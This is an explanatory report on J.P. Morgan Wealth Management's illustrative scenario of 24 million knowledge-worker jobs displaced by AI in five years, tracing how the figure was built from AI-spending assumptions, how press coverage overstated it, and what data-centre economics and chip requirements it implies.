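# J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's scenario of 24 million knowledge-worker jobs displaced by AI in five years

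## What the bank published and what its words mean

In November 2026, J.P. Morgan Wealth Management, which advises private clients of the American bank JPMorgan Chase on their investments, published a scenario in which artificial intelligence displaces about 24 million knowledge-worker jobs worldwide over five years. That is roughly 1.3% of the world's knowledge workforce each year, or about 6.5% over the whole period. Knowledge workers are people paid mainly to handle information, such as analysts, accountants, programmers and administrators. Estimates of their number vary because there is no agreed list of occupations that count. The bank's figures imply a world total of about 370 million.

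According to Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* (2026), the 24 million figure is based on two assumptions: companies devote half of their potential AI spending to replacing work they would otherwise employ people to do, and AI does that work for about half of what those employees would cost. The bank thinks AI is more likely to change the tasks within jobs than to eliminate the jobs, and it does not present this scenario as the most probable future.

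### An outlook for investors

The figure very probably comes from the bank's 2027 Outlook, "The Price of Progress", an annual publication for investment clients. The Outlook was out by 16 November, when J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026) summarised it and called it "newly released". Reports of the 24 million figure began on 27 November, when the Indian news agency ANI credited it to a J.P. Morgan Wealth Management report without giving a title.

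Neither that summary nor the long web page for the Outlook, J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Three forces. One global competition for capital*, contains the figure, but the web page covers a related subject. The bank's strategists add up what customers might pay for AI in the early 2030s, and they count business spending "inclusive of potential labor displacement". They refer readers to an appendix for their method, and a calculation about jobs could plausibly appear there.

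The original passage has not been found on the bank's public pages, so this report relies on press accounts for its wording. The two most useful, both dated 27 November, quote the bank directly: Open Magazine's article and the ANI text, which webindia123's *AI may put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk globally* (2026) carries in full. The calculation starts from $2.4 trillion of yearly corporate AI spending, a figure that comes from a less direct source, bdnews24.com's *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026). This Bangladeshi report of 1 December relies on the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

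The Global Investment Strategy Group, which J.P. Morgan Private Bank describes as a team of economists, market strategists and specialists in particular kinds of investment, wrote the Outlook. Its principal author is Jacob Manoukian, according to his biography in J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Fixed income*. He heads US investment strategy for both the Private Bank, which serves the very rich, and Wealth Management, where an adviser will take on a client with $25,000. Because the two businesses share staff, the same Outlook appears under two names. Wealth Management's chief executive, Kristin Lemkau, wrote in her foreword to the previous edition, J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Outlook 2026*, that its purpose was to help clients build a portfolio.

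The strategists are separate from the bank's research arm. In the legal notes beneath Klebnikov's (2026) version of the November summary, the bank tells readers not to regard the material as a research report and says that other parts of the bank may hold different views. On 2 December J.P. Morgan issued another outlook for 2027 with different forecasts, which Eastmoney's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026) reported without naming the division responsible. That outlook puts the S&P 500 share index at 8,200 at the end of 2027 and expects three more rises in US interest rates by March, while the Private Bank's strategists forecast 8,600 and two rises.

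The research side also publishes its own material on AI and employment. J.P. Morgan has quoted Brenda Duverce, an analyst on its Private Company Research team, on companies that reportedly use AI to augment or displace workers in routine roles, and has pointed to signs of displacement in certain industries. "JPMorgan says" could therefore refer to several groups, and the 24 million figure came from only one of them.

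J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's strategists estimate that customers will have to spend about $3 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s just to cover the cost of building and running the data centres, a threshold they call break-even revenue. They think revenue of about $3.5 trillion is plausible. Part of that would be money that companies now spend, or would have spent, on salaries, which is why an investment outlook discusses jobs. But the bank also lists job disruption and public opposition among the things that could slow the adoption of AI, so displacement could threaten the revenue too.

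The bank reached the 24 million figure by working back from what AI might earn, rather than starting from payrolls or vacancies. It also has a commercial interest in the subject. Klebnikov's page carries the usual disclosure that the bank may hold positions in the companies it discusses, or lend to them, and in its legal notes to the Outlook webcast the bank classes the communication as an advertisement under European Union rules. This doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but it does mean that the spending estimate needs checking against something other than the bank's own confidence that AI will be profitable.

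### Displacement, exposure and loss

Displacement means that AI takes over work that a person did or would have been hired to do. Jobs that go unfilled account for a good deal of the 24 million. ANI describes the replaced jobs as ones that "would otherwise have been filled", and the bank expects much of the adjustment to come through "roles left unfilled rather than layoffs".

If a company with a hundred analysts loses ten each year and used to hire ten replacements but now hires eight, it has displaced two jobs without dismissing anyone. Economists call this attrition. The people who lose out are applicants, who may never learn that the jobs would have existed. They will not appear in a count of layoffs, and they are not necessarily unemployed, since they may find work elsewhere. ANI's text on webindia123 blurs the distinction between jobs and workers by calling displaced roles in the United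 States "workers affected".

Counting unfilled posts as displaced jobs also blurs the distinction between changed tasks and lost jobs. If AI takes over a fifth of the work of each of five accountants, all five jobs have changed and none has gone, which is the outcome the bank considers likelier. If one accountant then retires and the manager finds that the other four can cover the work, one job has been displaced, although only the retirement has happened since. The bank expects changed tasks because "every job is ultimately a collection of tasks" and AI can so far handle only some of them. That is a good argument against whole occupations disappearing, but a weaker one against slower hiring.

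Saving time does not necessarily reduce head count. Chase, the group's retail bank, notes that productivity gains can also appear as fewer hours per worker and less pressure on wages. A company might also use the time to do more work. We would need employment records, not just the definition, to find out how often each of these happens.

Exposure is a much looser measure than displacement. It is the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. The Miami Herald cites an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that 300 million jobs worldwide are exposed to automation by AI, more than twelve times the J.P. Morgan figure. The two figures are compatible because a heavily exposed job can still be safe if the software is unreliable or the employer doesn't buy it, or buys it but keeps the staff. The Herald contrasts Goldman's estimate with an April 2026 analysis in which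 Manoukian and his colleague Justin Biemann argued that several constraints, including the shortcomings of current models, would hold displacement back.

The J.P. Morgan report's own exposure figure is that AI could in theory affect two-thirds of tasks, though it now assists with only 6% of US working hours. An unrelated two-thirds figure in the press coverage is the share of the displaced jobs that might be American.

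As the press describes the calculation, the 24 million is a gross figure, meaning it counts the jobs that disappear without subtracting those that appear elsewhere. Manoukian expects new work to follow. Fortune (2025) reported a note in which he concluded that the steam engine, electricity and computers had each created more jobs than they destroyed; for AI he predicted "violent task churn, then broad productivity growth". An earlier note from J.P. Morgan Private Bank gives an example from the computer age, when stenographers became obsolete and demand for programmers and financial analysts soared.

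Total employment can rise despite large gross job losses, as it has in the past, but AI may not repeat the pattern. Even if it does, a stenographer whose job disappears may not be the person who gets a new programming job. So a gross figure is still useful, because it gives some idea of how many positions would have to be replaced, even if all of them eventually are.

### A scenario is not a forecast

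The Outlook contains both forecasts, which state what its strategists expect to happen, and illustrative scenarios, which calculate what would follow if certain assumptions held, without assigning a probability. Their base case of 1.5% to 2% US growth in 2027 is a forecast, and anyone can check it at the end of that year. The figure of 24 million jobs comes from an illustrative scenario. If companies spend half as much on AI as it assumes, fewer jobs will go, but the calculation will still be correct, so readers can judge it only by whether its assumptions were reasonable.

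In a footnote to its comparison of AI's costs and revenues, J.P. Morgan Private Bank describes the estimates closest to the jobs figure as "illustrative" and "not a forecast". ANI also calls the 24 million figure "illustrative".

The strategists have also put numbers on a future they did not expect in an earlier note, where J.P. Morgan Private Bank described a sudden shock to employment that it called "the doomsday scenario". The bank said it thought gradual disruption was more likely. Some of the numbers came from asking a language model, which put displacement at 3% to 6% of the US workforce within one to three years. The new scenario has more economics behind it, but the earlier note shows that the strategists may publish a number to tell clients how large a risk is, without predicting that it will happen.

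### From "could" to "warns"

The first press reports kept most of these distinctions. ANI opened with "could displace" and "under an illustrative scenario", gave both assumptions, and reported the bank's view that changed tasks were more likely than displacement. The headlines left some of this out. Deccan Chronicle ran the ANI text under the title *AI May Threaten 24 Million Global Jobs In Five Years* (2026), which mentions neither the scenario nor knowledge workers. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Displace 24 Million Knowledge-Worker Jobs Worldwide In 5 Years* also omitted the scenario, although its editors put the point about changed tasks directly underneath. Open Magazine's article explains the conditions carefully, but the page has a second title, for browsers and search engines, that begins "AI Threatens 24 Million Jobs".

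By 1 December the story had reached Bangladesh through NDTV, and the wording had become stronger. In the headline at bdnews24.com, JPMorgan "warns" that white-collar jobs "face AI disruption". A warning implies that the speaker expects something to happen, which a scenario does not. In the article, "up to 24 million" roles could be "affected". "Up to" presents the figure as a maximum, although it would rise if companies spent more or if AI replaced a larger share of work. "Affected" could mean displacement, exposure or merely a change in someone's working day. The site's Bengali edition (2026) dropped the conditional from its headline, which translates as "AI will affect 24 million jobs in five years", though it adds that this is J.P. Morgan's fear.

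Some coverage distorted the US figure more than the total. ANI makes the figure conditional, saying that if two-thirds of the displaced roles were in the United States, about 16 million would be there. This adds an assumption about geography to the two about spending and cost. Below its headline, bdnews24.com writes that analysts "have estimated" 16 million US jobs, and its article presents the two-thirds share as a fact about the total. A reader of that version would reasonably conclude that the bank had studied where the losses would fall and found most of them in the United States.

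Manab Zamin (2026), a Bengali daily that also relied on NDTV, similarly presented the assumption that half of corporate AI spending would replace labour as a finding. It reported that the bank's analysis found many companies now see AI as a direct substitute for employees rather than a complement to them. Such a finding would be important evidence about employers' intentions, but the fuller accounts from ANI and Open Magazine describe substitution as an input to the calculation and don't mention a survey.

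Both Bangladeshi outlets also stress the danger to new graduates, who would often have taken the posts that go unfilled. ANI's text does not mention this danger, and it may be NDTV's interpretation rather than the bank's. bdnews24.com also reports, in the middle of its account of the scenario, that 93% of business leaders plan to deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. That figure comes from a study of India by KPMG India and the Confederation of Indian Industry rather than from the bank, and those leaders plan to use the agents alongside their staff.

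## How AI spending is turned into a number of jobs

The scenario assumes companies buy AI instead of labour. If software that does the work of a $100,000 employee costs $50,000 a year, a company can replace twenty employees for $1 million a year. The 24 million figure comes from essentially the same calculation for the whole world.

The calculation starts with enterprise AI spending, which is what companies pay each year to use AI, not what technology firms spend to build it. In the scenario, this spending reaches about $2.4 trillion a year by the early 2030s. The bank assumes that half of it replaces labour (the replacement share) and that the AI costs half as much as the employees it replaces (the cost ratio).

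Most press accounts include only some of these inputs. *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* includes the spending and the replacement share but no cost ratio, while the ANI text in Free Press Journal includes the share and the ratio but no spending. A Gujarati report by Akila News (2026) includes all three.

### From dollars to posts

The reported inputs fit together in this formula:

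**jobs displaced = (replacement share × enterprise AI spending) ÷ (cost ratio × yearly cost of an employee)**

In the scenario, the number of jobs displaced is the money companies spend on replacing labour divided by what they pay for AI to do one employee's work for a year.

Half of $2.4 trillion is $1.2 trillion. Because the AI costs half as much as people, that $1.2 trillion buys work that would have cost companies $2.4 trillion if employees had done it. For this to equal 24 million jobs, each employee must cost about $100,000 a year, and the AI that replaces each one about $50,000.

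The $100,000 is inferred from the published figures, and none of the press accounts quotes a wage from the bank. Its strategists may have calculated the number of jobs differently, for example by taking the displaced wages as a share of all knowledge workers' wages and applying that share to the number of knowledge workers. Because the published figures are rounded, any cost per employee between about $96,000 and $104,000 would fit them.

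The replacement share and the cost ratio are both one half, so they cancel out, and dividing the full $2.4 trillion by $100,000 also gives 24 million. This shortcut works only when the two values are equal.

The cost ratio also changes how much AI companies can earn from replacing people. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Jobs in the AI revolution* says that "the total addressable market for AI is human labor", and reports that some investors saw the 71 million knowledge workers in the United States, at an average salary of $85,000, as a $6 trillion opportunity. That $6 trillion is the workers' total pay, so if AI sells for half the price of labour, replacing all of them would bring in only $3 trillion. At that price, AI companies have to displace two dollars of pay for every dollar they earn from replacing workers, so even a moderate revenue target implies many displaced jobs.

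The bank used a very different method in an earlier analysis, published by Chase with data to the end of 2023. It adapted an International Monetary Fund framework for identifying jobs that AI could displace, then assumed that AI would automate half of the vulnerable American jobs over 20 years. Because this method starts from the number of vulnerable jobs, its estimate cannot exceed that number, but it does not show whether anyone will pay for the automation.

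The spending formula has the opposite weakness, because it sets no upper limit on the number of displaced jobs. If all enterprise AI spending went toward replacing employees and AI cost a twentieth as much as an employee, the formula would give 480 million displaced jobs, more than the total number of knowledge workers implied by the bank's figures. The formula also doesn't account for whether AI can do the work.

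### Checking the wage and the head count

The bank's other published numbers allow a rough check on the $100,000. Spread evenly over five years, 24 million jobs is 4.8 million a year. If that is 1.3% of the world's knowledge workers, there are about 370 million of them, or between 355 million and 385 million allowing for rounding in the percentage.

In a video for J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *The Price of Progress*, the bank says its $3.5 trillion estimate of yearly AI revenue equals about 9% of global knowledge-worker wages. That implies total wages of about $39 trillion, or roughly $105,000 for each of the 370 million workers. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management estimates the revenue at $3.6 trillion, which would make the average about $108,000 if the 9% still applied.

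Both results are close to $100,000, which suggests that the formula is at least a good approximation of what the bank did. They don't show that the wage is realistic, because the same strategists produced all of these figures, very likely from a single estimate of the world's wage bill. An error in that estimate would affect them all.

The bank's figures may contain an error, because together they imply that knowledge workers outside the United States earn more than those in it, which is very hard to believe. For 2025, the bank counts 71 million American knowledge workers at $85,000 each, or about $6 trillion in wages. Subtracting these workers and their pay from the implied world totals leaves about 300 million knowledge workers in other countries sharing some $33 trillion, or about $110,000 each.

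Either non-salary costs or future raises could explain the gap between $85,000 and $100,000 for an American employee. Employers also pay for insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, and if these added a quarter to an $85,000 salary, the total would be about $106,000. The scenario is set in the early 2030s, and six years of 3% raises would take $85,000 to about $101,000 even without those added costs. Neither adjustment explains a world average of about $100,000, and the remark in the video is about wages, not total employment costs.

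The two notes may define knowledge workers differently, but more likely the bank valued the world's office jobs at close to American rates. That would matter less if most of the displaced jobs were American, as the bank assumes in one version of the scenario, but it would greatly affect the comparison with global wages. If the 370 million workers cost an average of $50,000, their total pay would be $18.5 trillion, and $3.5 trillion of AI revenue would be 19% of it instead of 9%.

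It isn't clear which official total to compare with the bank's head count of 370 million. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, collects employment statistics by occupation, but the press accounts don't list the occupations that the bank included. For now, the bank is the only source for both the head count and the wage.

### How much each assumption matters

The table shows how the number of displaced jobs changes with the other assumptions when enterprise AI spending stays at $2.4 trillion. All the results are calculated from the formula, and the bank has published only the 24 million figure.

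| Change to the scenario | Yearly cost of AI per replaced post | Posts displaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 24 million |
| Replacement share of one quarter | $50,000 | 12 million |
| Cost ratio of 0.8 | $80,000 | 15 million |
| Employee cost of $85,000 | $42,500 | 28 million |
| Employee cost of $50,000 | $25,000 | 48 million |
| Replacement share of one quarter and cost ratio of 0.8 | $80,000 | 7.5 million |

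None of these alternatives is extreme, but the highest result is more than six times the lowest. The figure of 24 million therefore depends heavily on two round-number assumptions, each set at one half, and on a wage that the bank has not disclosed.

The table also makes the assumptions look more independent than they are. The bank's $2.4 trillion estimate of business spending on AI includes what companies would pay to replace people, so if they replaced fewer, they would presumably spend less in total. Suppose they still spent $1.2 trillion on other uses of AI, but only $400 billion on replacement. Replacement would be one quarter of the total, as in the second row, but the total would be $1.6 trillion, and 8 million jobs would be displaced instead of 12 million.

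Halving the assumed cost of an employee to $50,000 doubles the number of displaced jobs only if AI still costs half as much as the employee, which would be $25,000 per job. But a software company may charge an employer in Manila about as much as one in New York. If AI still cost $50,000 per job, $1.2 trillion would still pay for replacing 24 million jobs, but these employers would save nothing by replacing anyone. Low wages abroad could therefore lead to more displacement than the bank calculates, or much less, depending on how AI companies set their prices.

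### Why cheaper AI displaces more people

With spending fixed, the number of displaced jobs rises as AI gets cheaper. AI would displace 48 million people if it cost a quarter as much as an employee, and 15 million if it cost 80% as much. This is because the formula assumes companies will spend the full $1.2 trillion whatever the price, so they buy more AI when it is cheaper.

The formula gives strange results when AI is expensive. If AI cost as much as an employee, the formula would still give 12 million displaced jobs, although most companies would have little reason to replace employees with AI. If AI cost twice as much, it would give 6 million. A company would normally compare the two costs before spending anything.

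Spending would also change when AI got cheaper. If the price per replaced job fell from $50,000 to $25,000 and companies replaced no more jobs than before, they would spend $600 billion instead of $1.2 trillion. Spending would stay the same only if the number of replaced jobs doubled.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Changing the cost ratio while holding spending constant means assuming an elasticity of exactly 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, halving the price of AI would raise the number of displaced jobs from 24 million to about 34 million and cut replacement spending to about $850 billion. If it were 1.5, the same price cut would raise the number to about 68 million and spending to about $1.7 trillion.

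Cheaper AI probably does displace more people, as the formula implies, but the size of the change depends on how strongly companies respond to lower prices, which nobody has measured for this purpose. The response may well be weak in the short run, because companies need time to reorganise their data and redesign their work, as J.P. Morgan Private Bank pointed out in its 2025 note, and a lower price doesn't remove that delay.

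The price of AI also matters to the investors for whom the bank wrote the scenario. The bank's estimate of plausible AI revenue exceeds the data centres' break-even revenue by only about $500 billion. If the price halved and companies replaced no more people than before, the $600 billion in lost revenue would exceed that margin. Cheaper AI could therefore harm both employees and the owners of data centres.

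### 24 million in total, not 24 million a year

In the scenario, keeping one post replaced by AI costs a company $50,000 every year, just as employing someone means paying a salary every year. Spending $2.4 trillion a year therefore keeps the same 24 million people displaced, rather than displacing another 24 million each year.

Spending of $1.2 trillion a year therefore supports a total of 24 million replaced jobs, reached at the end of the five years. The average increase is 4.8 million jobs a year, which is where the 1.3% comes from. If 24 million jobs were replaced each year, the five-year total would be 120 million, about a third of the implied workforce.

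The 1.3% a year is an average, and the actual rate could vary widely. If replacement spending rose by $240 billion each year, AI would displace another 4.8 million jobs each year. But if that spending doubled every year and still ended at $1.2 trillion, 12 million jobs, or about 3.2% of the world's knowledge workers, would be displaced in the last year alone. Applicants would then have far less time to adjust.

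The formula also counts all the AI spending at the end of the five years as added during them. But companies already spend money on AI, and some of that may already replace labour. If a tenth of the final spending that replaces labour were in place at the start, 2.4 million of the 24 million jobs would already be gone, leaving 21.6 million to be displaced over the five years.

Once AI spending stopped rising, new displacement would stop too, as long as the price of AI and the cost of employees stayed the same. The 24 million jobs would remain displaced for as long as companies kept up that spending. If companies cut their AI budgets, the formula would give a smaller number, as though they immediately hired people again. In practice they might not hire again, especially if they had found ways to manage without the work.

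### What the calculation leaves out

The result is a gross loss because the formula doesn't count jobs created elsewhere. Companies in the scenario save $1.2 trillion a year by spending $1.2 trillion on AI instead of $2.4 trillion on people, and these savings could fund some of the new jobs. J.P. Morgan Private Bank expects businesses to reinvest much of their savings in growth, and expects more jobs at the companies that build AI software and integrate it into other firms' systems.

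If companies spent the entire saving on new employees at $100,000 each, they could hire 12 million people, leaving a net loss of 12 million jobs. The net loss is the same at any cost ratio. Cheaper AI displaces more people for the same money, but it also leaves a larger saving to spend on hiring. The net loss equals the 12 million employees who could have been paid with the $1.2 trillion moved from wages to AI. Some of that money would pay people who work for the AI companies and their suppliers. But companies are unlikely to spend all their savings on staff when they could pay dividends or buy more AI.

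Lower prices could also create work. The bank's 2025 note gives the example of cash machines, which helped reduce the number of tellers in an average American bank branch from 20 to 13. Banks then opened far more branches, and overall employment rose. At 13 tellers per branch, banks needed about 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Similarly, if AI cut the hours an accounting firm needs for each client by a third, the firm would need 50% more clients to keep its staff equally busy.

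Whether it can find them depends on the industry. The consultancy BCG accounts for this in its own analysis of AI and jobs by estimating how strongly demand in each industry responds to prices and asking whether lower costs would lead to more output. The J.P. Morgan strategists expect cheaper legal advice to reach more households and small businesses, which seems plausible because many people with legal problems now do without a lawyer. Companies seem less likely to want 50% more statutory audits, and a single worldwide formula can't capture this difference.

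AI may also do work that nobody does today. The bank's examples are calls to prospective customers and customer-service calls that a company makes without waiting for a complaint. Spending on these displaces no one, so in the scenario it belongs in the half of AI spending that isn't for replacing workers. But that half could still lead to job losses. If a company buys software to make its analysts more productive and later needs fewer of them, the formula counts no displacement, because the money was for productivity.

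Wages would change too. If competition from AI led applicants to accept $80,000 for a job that used to cost the employer $100,000, AI at $50,000 would have a cost ratio of 0.625 instead of 0.5, and some employers would keep hiring. A count of jobs would not include the worker's loss of pay. Using one employee cost for everyone also hides differences between workers, because pay may be rising for experienced staff. The Miami Herald cites research published in February 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which found wages rising in AI-exposed occupations that value knowledge gained through experience, while entry-level workers who rely on textbook knowledge faced growing competition from automated systems.

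Some of the omissions could make the figure too low. People who lose their income buy less, so other companies may cut jobs that AI didn't directly affect. In one of the bank's market notes, Chase describes how mass unemployment would lower wages, consumption and US output before productivity gains brought growth back. Unemployment could also stay high until enough people had retrained for work that AI can't do. The formula leaves out these secondary losses. It also assumes that businesses keep spending $2.4 trillion a year on AI while their customers have less money.

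## Whether companies will spend that much on AI

To reach its jobs figure, J.P. Morgan Wealth Management assumes that companies will pay $2.4 trillion a year for AI. It estimates that in the early 2030s customers would have to spend roughly $2.9 trillion a year to cover the costs of the data centres it expects to exist worldwide by the end of 2029. It puts potential spending by businesses, consumers and governments at about $3.6 trillion. Both estimates depend on how much capacity companies build, how widely people adopt AI and what customers end up paying.

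The Outlook's web page rounds these to $3 trillion and $3.5 trillion, which cuts the margin between them from $700 billion to $500 billion. J.P. Morgan Private Bank calls the smaller margin "a reasonable yet uncertain cushion".

Press accounts suggest that businesses account for $2.4 trillion of the $3.6 trillion, which would leave $1.2 trillion from consumers and governments. In the scenario, half of the business spending, or $1.2 trillion, replaces work that employees would have done, and the other half covers everything else companies do with AI. This split is calculated by subtraction and does not come from the bank.

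### What break-even revenue covers

The strategists work out how much revenue each gigawatt of data centres needs per year. The industry measures the size of data centres in gigawatts of electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. The revenue has to cover operating costs, recover the price of the equipment over its useful life, and give lenders and shareholders a return before tax. The strategists then multiply this figure by the number of gigawatts to get the total revenue needed per year. The bank assumes that accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, last five years.

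As an example with invented numbers, suppose a data centre costs $50 billion, with $35 billion going to accelerators and $15 billion to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Running it costs $2 billion a year, and investors want a 10% return. Paying off the accelerators in five equal yearly instalments, including that return, takes $9.2 billion a year. Paying off the buildings and power equipment the same way over 20 years takes another $1.8 billion a year. With running costs, the data centre has to earn $13 billion a year.

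If the accelerators lasted only four years, it would have to earn $14.8 billion. Raising the investors' return from 10% to 12% would make less difference, for a total of $13.7 billion. Owners might well replace accelerators early if newer ones did the same work with much less electricity, so the five-year assumption matters at least as much as interest rates.

Break-even revenue includes the return that investors want, so a data centre can fall short of it and still bring in more cash than it costs to run. The data centre in the example needs $13 billion to break even but only $2 billion to keep operating. If it earned $8 billion, its owner would lose money on the original investment but still be better off running it than closing it.

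If total revenue fell short of $2.9 trillion, companies could therefore keep using AI, probably at lower prices as data centres competed for customers. Investors would have less reason to build more data centres. But the lower prices might encourage employers to replace more people, so poor returns for investors would not necessarily protect jobs.

The revenue target also rises as technology companies build more. In January, Aliaga estimated in *How is AI being monetized?* (2026) that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. A target of $2.9 trillion would require about $156 a month from each user. The two estimates cover different amounts of capacity, since the newer one includes data centres that companies expect to build over the next three years. Building plans also grew quickly during 2026. Aliaga expected the hyperscalers,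 the largest cloud computing companies, to invest $533 billion that year. By November, Stephen Parker, who co-heads the Private Bank's strategy group, put AI capital spending at about $800 billion, 50% more than in January.

### How much depends on replacing employees

Without the $1.2 trillion for replacing labour, potential spending would be $2.4 trillion, $500 billion below break-even. At the scenario's price of about $50,000 a year for each replaced job, closing that gap would require displacing 10 million jobs. With the bank's rounded figures, the gap would be $700 billion and the number of jobs 14 million. These are calculations from the bank's figures, and the bank does not say that any particular number of jobs must be lost for the data centres to break even.

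Investors could therefore break even with far less displacement than the scenario assumes, but only if all the other spending happens. The table shows how much spending on labour replacement would be needed to offset a shortfall in the other spending.

| Spending on everything except replacing labour | Needed from replacing labour | Posts displaced |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 trillion, as in the scenario | $0.5 trillion | 10 million |
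| 10% less | $0.74 trillion | 15 million |
| 20% less | $0.98 trillion | 20 million |
| 30% less | $1.22 trillion | 24 million |

New kinds of revenue could also fill the gap. An extra $500 billion would add about 21% to the $2.4 trillion. The Private Bank suggests physical AI (AI in places like factories and transport) as one source. It argues that electricity, computers and the internet all led to uses that became possible only once the infrastructure existed. That is a reasonable reading of history, but it isn't an estimate of how much such uses of AI will earn by the early 2030s.

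Companies might also pay as much for AI that helps their employees as for AI that replaces them. If software costing $50,000 a year doubles the output of an analyst who costs $100,000, the company gets a second analyst's work for half the cost. A company with two analysts could keep both and sell twice as much work if it had enough clients, but would probably keep only one if it had no new clients. Either way, the AI company earns $50,000 a year for each analyst who uses the software.

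The case for investing therefore depends on AI doing a lot of valuable work, but that work doesn't have to displace jobs.

The gap would also close if technology companies built less. With 20% less capacity, break-even revenue would fall to about $2.3 trillion, which the other spending could cover even if AI replaced no workers. But potential revenue might also fall, because the companies would have less computing power to sell.

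Other banks' estimates are no more reassuring for investors. According to Dubach's *Every Bulge Bracket Bank Agrees on AI*, UBS puts the AI revenue opportunity at $2.6 trillion by 2030. That is $300 billion below J.P. Morgan's break-even figure, although 12% growth the following year would pass it. The comparison is rough because the banks may define AI revenue differently.

### How fast spending would have to grow

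According to the Private Bank, $3.5 trillion of AI revenue would be about a fifth of the revenue of S&P 500 companies, a little more than half of today's global spending on information technology, and more than the revenue of either the car or the oil industry. The $2.4 trillion from businesses alone would be roughly a third of today's IT spending. Companies are unlikely to free up that much money by cancelling other software, which helps explain why the strategists looked to wages.

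Neither the Outlook's web page nor the November summary gives a figure for what companies now pay for AI, and adding up AI companies' sales would overstate it. If an insurer pays Anthropic $1 million and Anthropic pays Amazon $600,000 of it for computing, the two suppliers' sales total $1.6 million, but the insurer has spent only $1 million. AI companies also rent computers with money from investors, which raises cloud companies' sales without showing that any customer wants the product. This matters most for the smaller cloud companies known as neoclouds. Sitara Sundar, the Private Bank's head of alternative investment strategy, said in the Outlook webcast that most of their customers are AI businesses and startups.

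The required growth depends on how much companies spend on AI now. If they spend $200 billion a year, reaching $2.4 trillion in five years would take growth of 64% a year. Starting from $100 billion, it would take 89% a year, and starting from $400 billion, 43%, which is still a sixfold increase over five years. These starting points are examples rather than estimates.

Steady percentage growth would also put much of the increase near the end. At 64% a year, companies would add about $940 billion in the fifth year, nearly 40% of the final total. The smaller increases in the early years could disappoint investors and reassure employees even if the scenario was on course.

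Share prices are a poor guide to whether customers will spend this much. Gupta and Roberts (2026) noted in *AI's next act doesn't have to choose* that investors who worried about the return on AI spending bought shares in chipmakers, because chipmakers collect revenue while the infrastructure is being built. A chipmaker can therefore do very well before anyone knows whether the data centres will have enough customers.

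Profits at companies that use AI are more relevant. Sundar said that S&P 500 companies that talk about using AI in their daily business had reported stronger margins and earnings growth than those that don't, even outside the technology sector. If AI caused the difference, other companies would have good reason to buy it. But the difference may exist because well-run companies are quicker to adopt AI, or more eager to talk about it.

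Sundar said that a handful of companies account for much of the business use of AI, and that one of the main risks to the Outlook is that adoption fails to broaden. According to ANI's text on webindia123, the J.P. Morgan report also said that AI investments would deliver the expected returns only if businesses outside technology moved beyond pilot programmes.

*Job destroyer?*, a spring 2026 note from J.P. Morgan Private Bank, cites corporate studies in which companies took 18 to 36 months to go from a pilot to full use, even with products simpler than AI, such as sales management software. At that pace, a company that began an AI pilot at the start of 2028 would reach full use between the middle of 2029 and the end of 2030. That is soon enough for the scenario, but it leaves little time for companies that start later or need a second attempt.

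Households would also have to pay a good deal. If consumers supplied all of the $1.2 trillion that the scenario leaves to them and governments, they would pay about $65 a month per iPhone user on Aliaga's scale. J.P. Morgan expects companies and institutions to bear most of the infrastructure's cost through productivity gains, according to *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns*, an article on the trade site Techstrong. If consumers and governments spend less than the scenario assumes, the data centres will depend even more on spending by employers.

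### Who pays for the data centres

Technology companies have to pay for the data centres years before they know whether that revenue will come. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending will approach $800 billion in 2026, about five times what they spent in 2023, and exceed $1 trillion a year from 2027. The Techstrong article puts their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before capital spending, at more than $700 billion a year. Unless that cash flow has grown a great deal, the companies may have to borrow or sell shares to fund their plans.

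Companies have already begun to borrow more. JPMorgan argued in its midyear outlook in June that the debt markets were holding up, Estrada reported in *What bubble?* (2026). In a presentation on data-centre growth, Joyce Chang of J.P. Morgan put the total funding needed at $5.3 trillion. She expected about $1.5 trillion to come from companies' own cash and another $1.5 trillion from high-grade bonds. After counting shares and other kinds of debt, she estimated that $1.4 trillion would still have to come from what she called alternative capital. According to the Techstrong article, this will probably require private lenders, and perhaps more government support.

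Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and raise the revenue needed to break even. Large cloud companies can absorb some of the extra cost because they have other profitable businesses. Many neoclouds have more debt and less certain revenue, so lenders could stop their projects first.

The largest companies could also use their wealth to keep building data centres after it stops making sense. Cembalest, Gross and colleagues argue in *AI-conscious asset allocation* that rich companies' willingness to subsidise the boom protects it from the failures that ended earlier ones, but may sustain overinvestment "long past the point of adequate returns". If they are right, continued spending on data centres would be weak evidence that customers are about to pay $2.9 trillion a year.

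According to the spring note from J.P. Morgan Private Bank, displacement itself could also lead investors to stop financing the data centres, if the damage to employment, consumer spending or existing businesses outweighed the benefits of AI.

### Whether there would be enough chips and power

The same note estimates how many GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator, it would take to replace 10 million workers. A GPU can run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. If a GPU could do an hour of human work in an hour, 2.4 million GPUs would be enough.

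The bank thinks current GPUs are much less capable than that. A white-collar worker costs about $50 an hour, while renting a GPU can cost $2.50 an hour. The bank reasons that employers would already have switched if a GPU could match a person. It therefore assumes, from the 20-to-1 price ratio, that an hour of human work takes a GPU 20 hours. Replacing 10 million workers would then require nearly 50 million GPUs.

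This is a weak way to measure what a chip can do, though the estimate gives a rough idea of the scale. Employers may be slow to switch because they have to reorganise their work or because mistakes would be expensive, and the note discusses both obstacles. Some tasks may also be beyond current models, however many chips they use.

The scenario requires AI to do an hour of human work in less than 20 hours of GPU time. At $2.50 an hour, 20 hours of GPU time cost $50, the same as an hour of the employee's work, so the employer would save nothing. For AI to cost half as much, an hour of human work could take at most 10 hours of GPU time, even with no markup by the AI company. At that rate, replacing 24 million people would take about 57 million GPUs running day and night.

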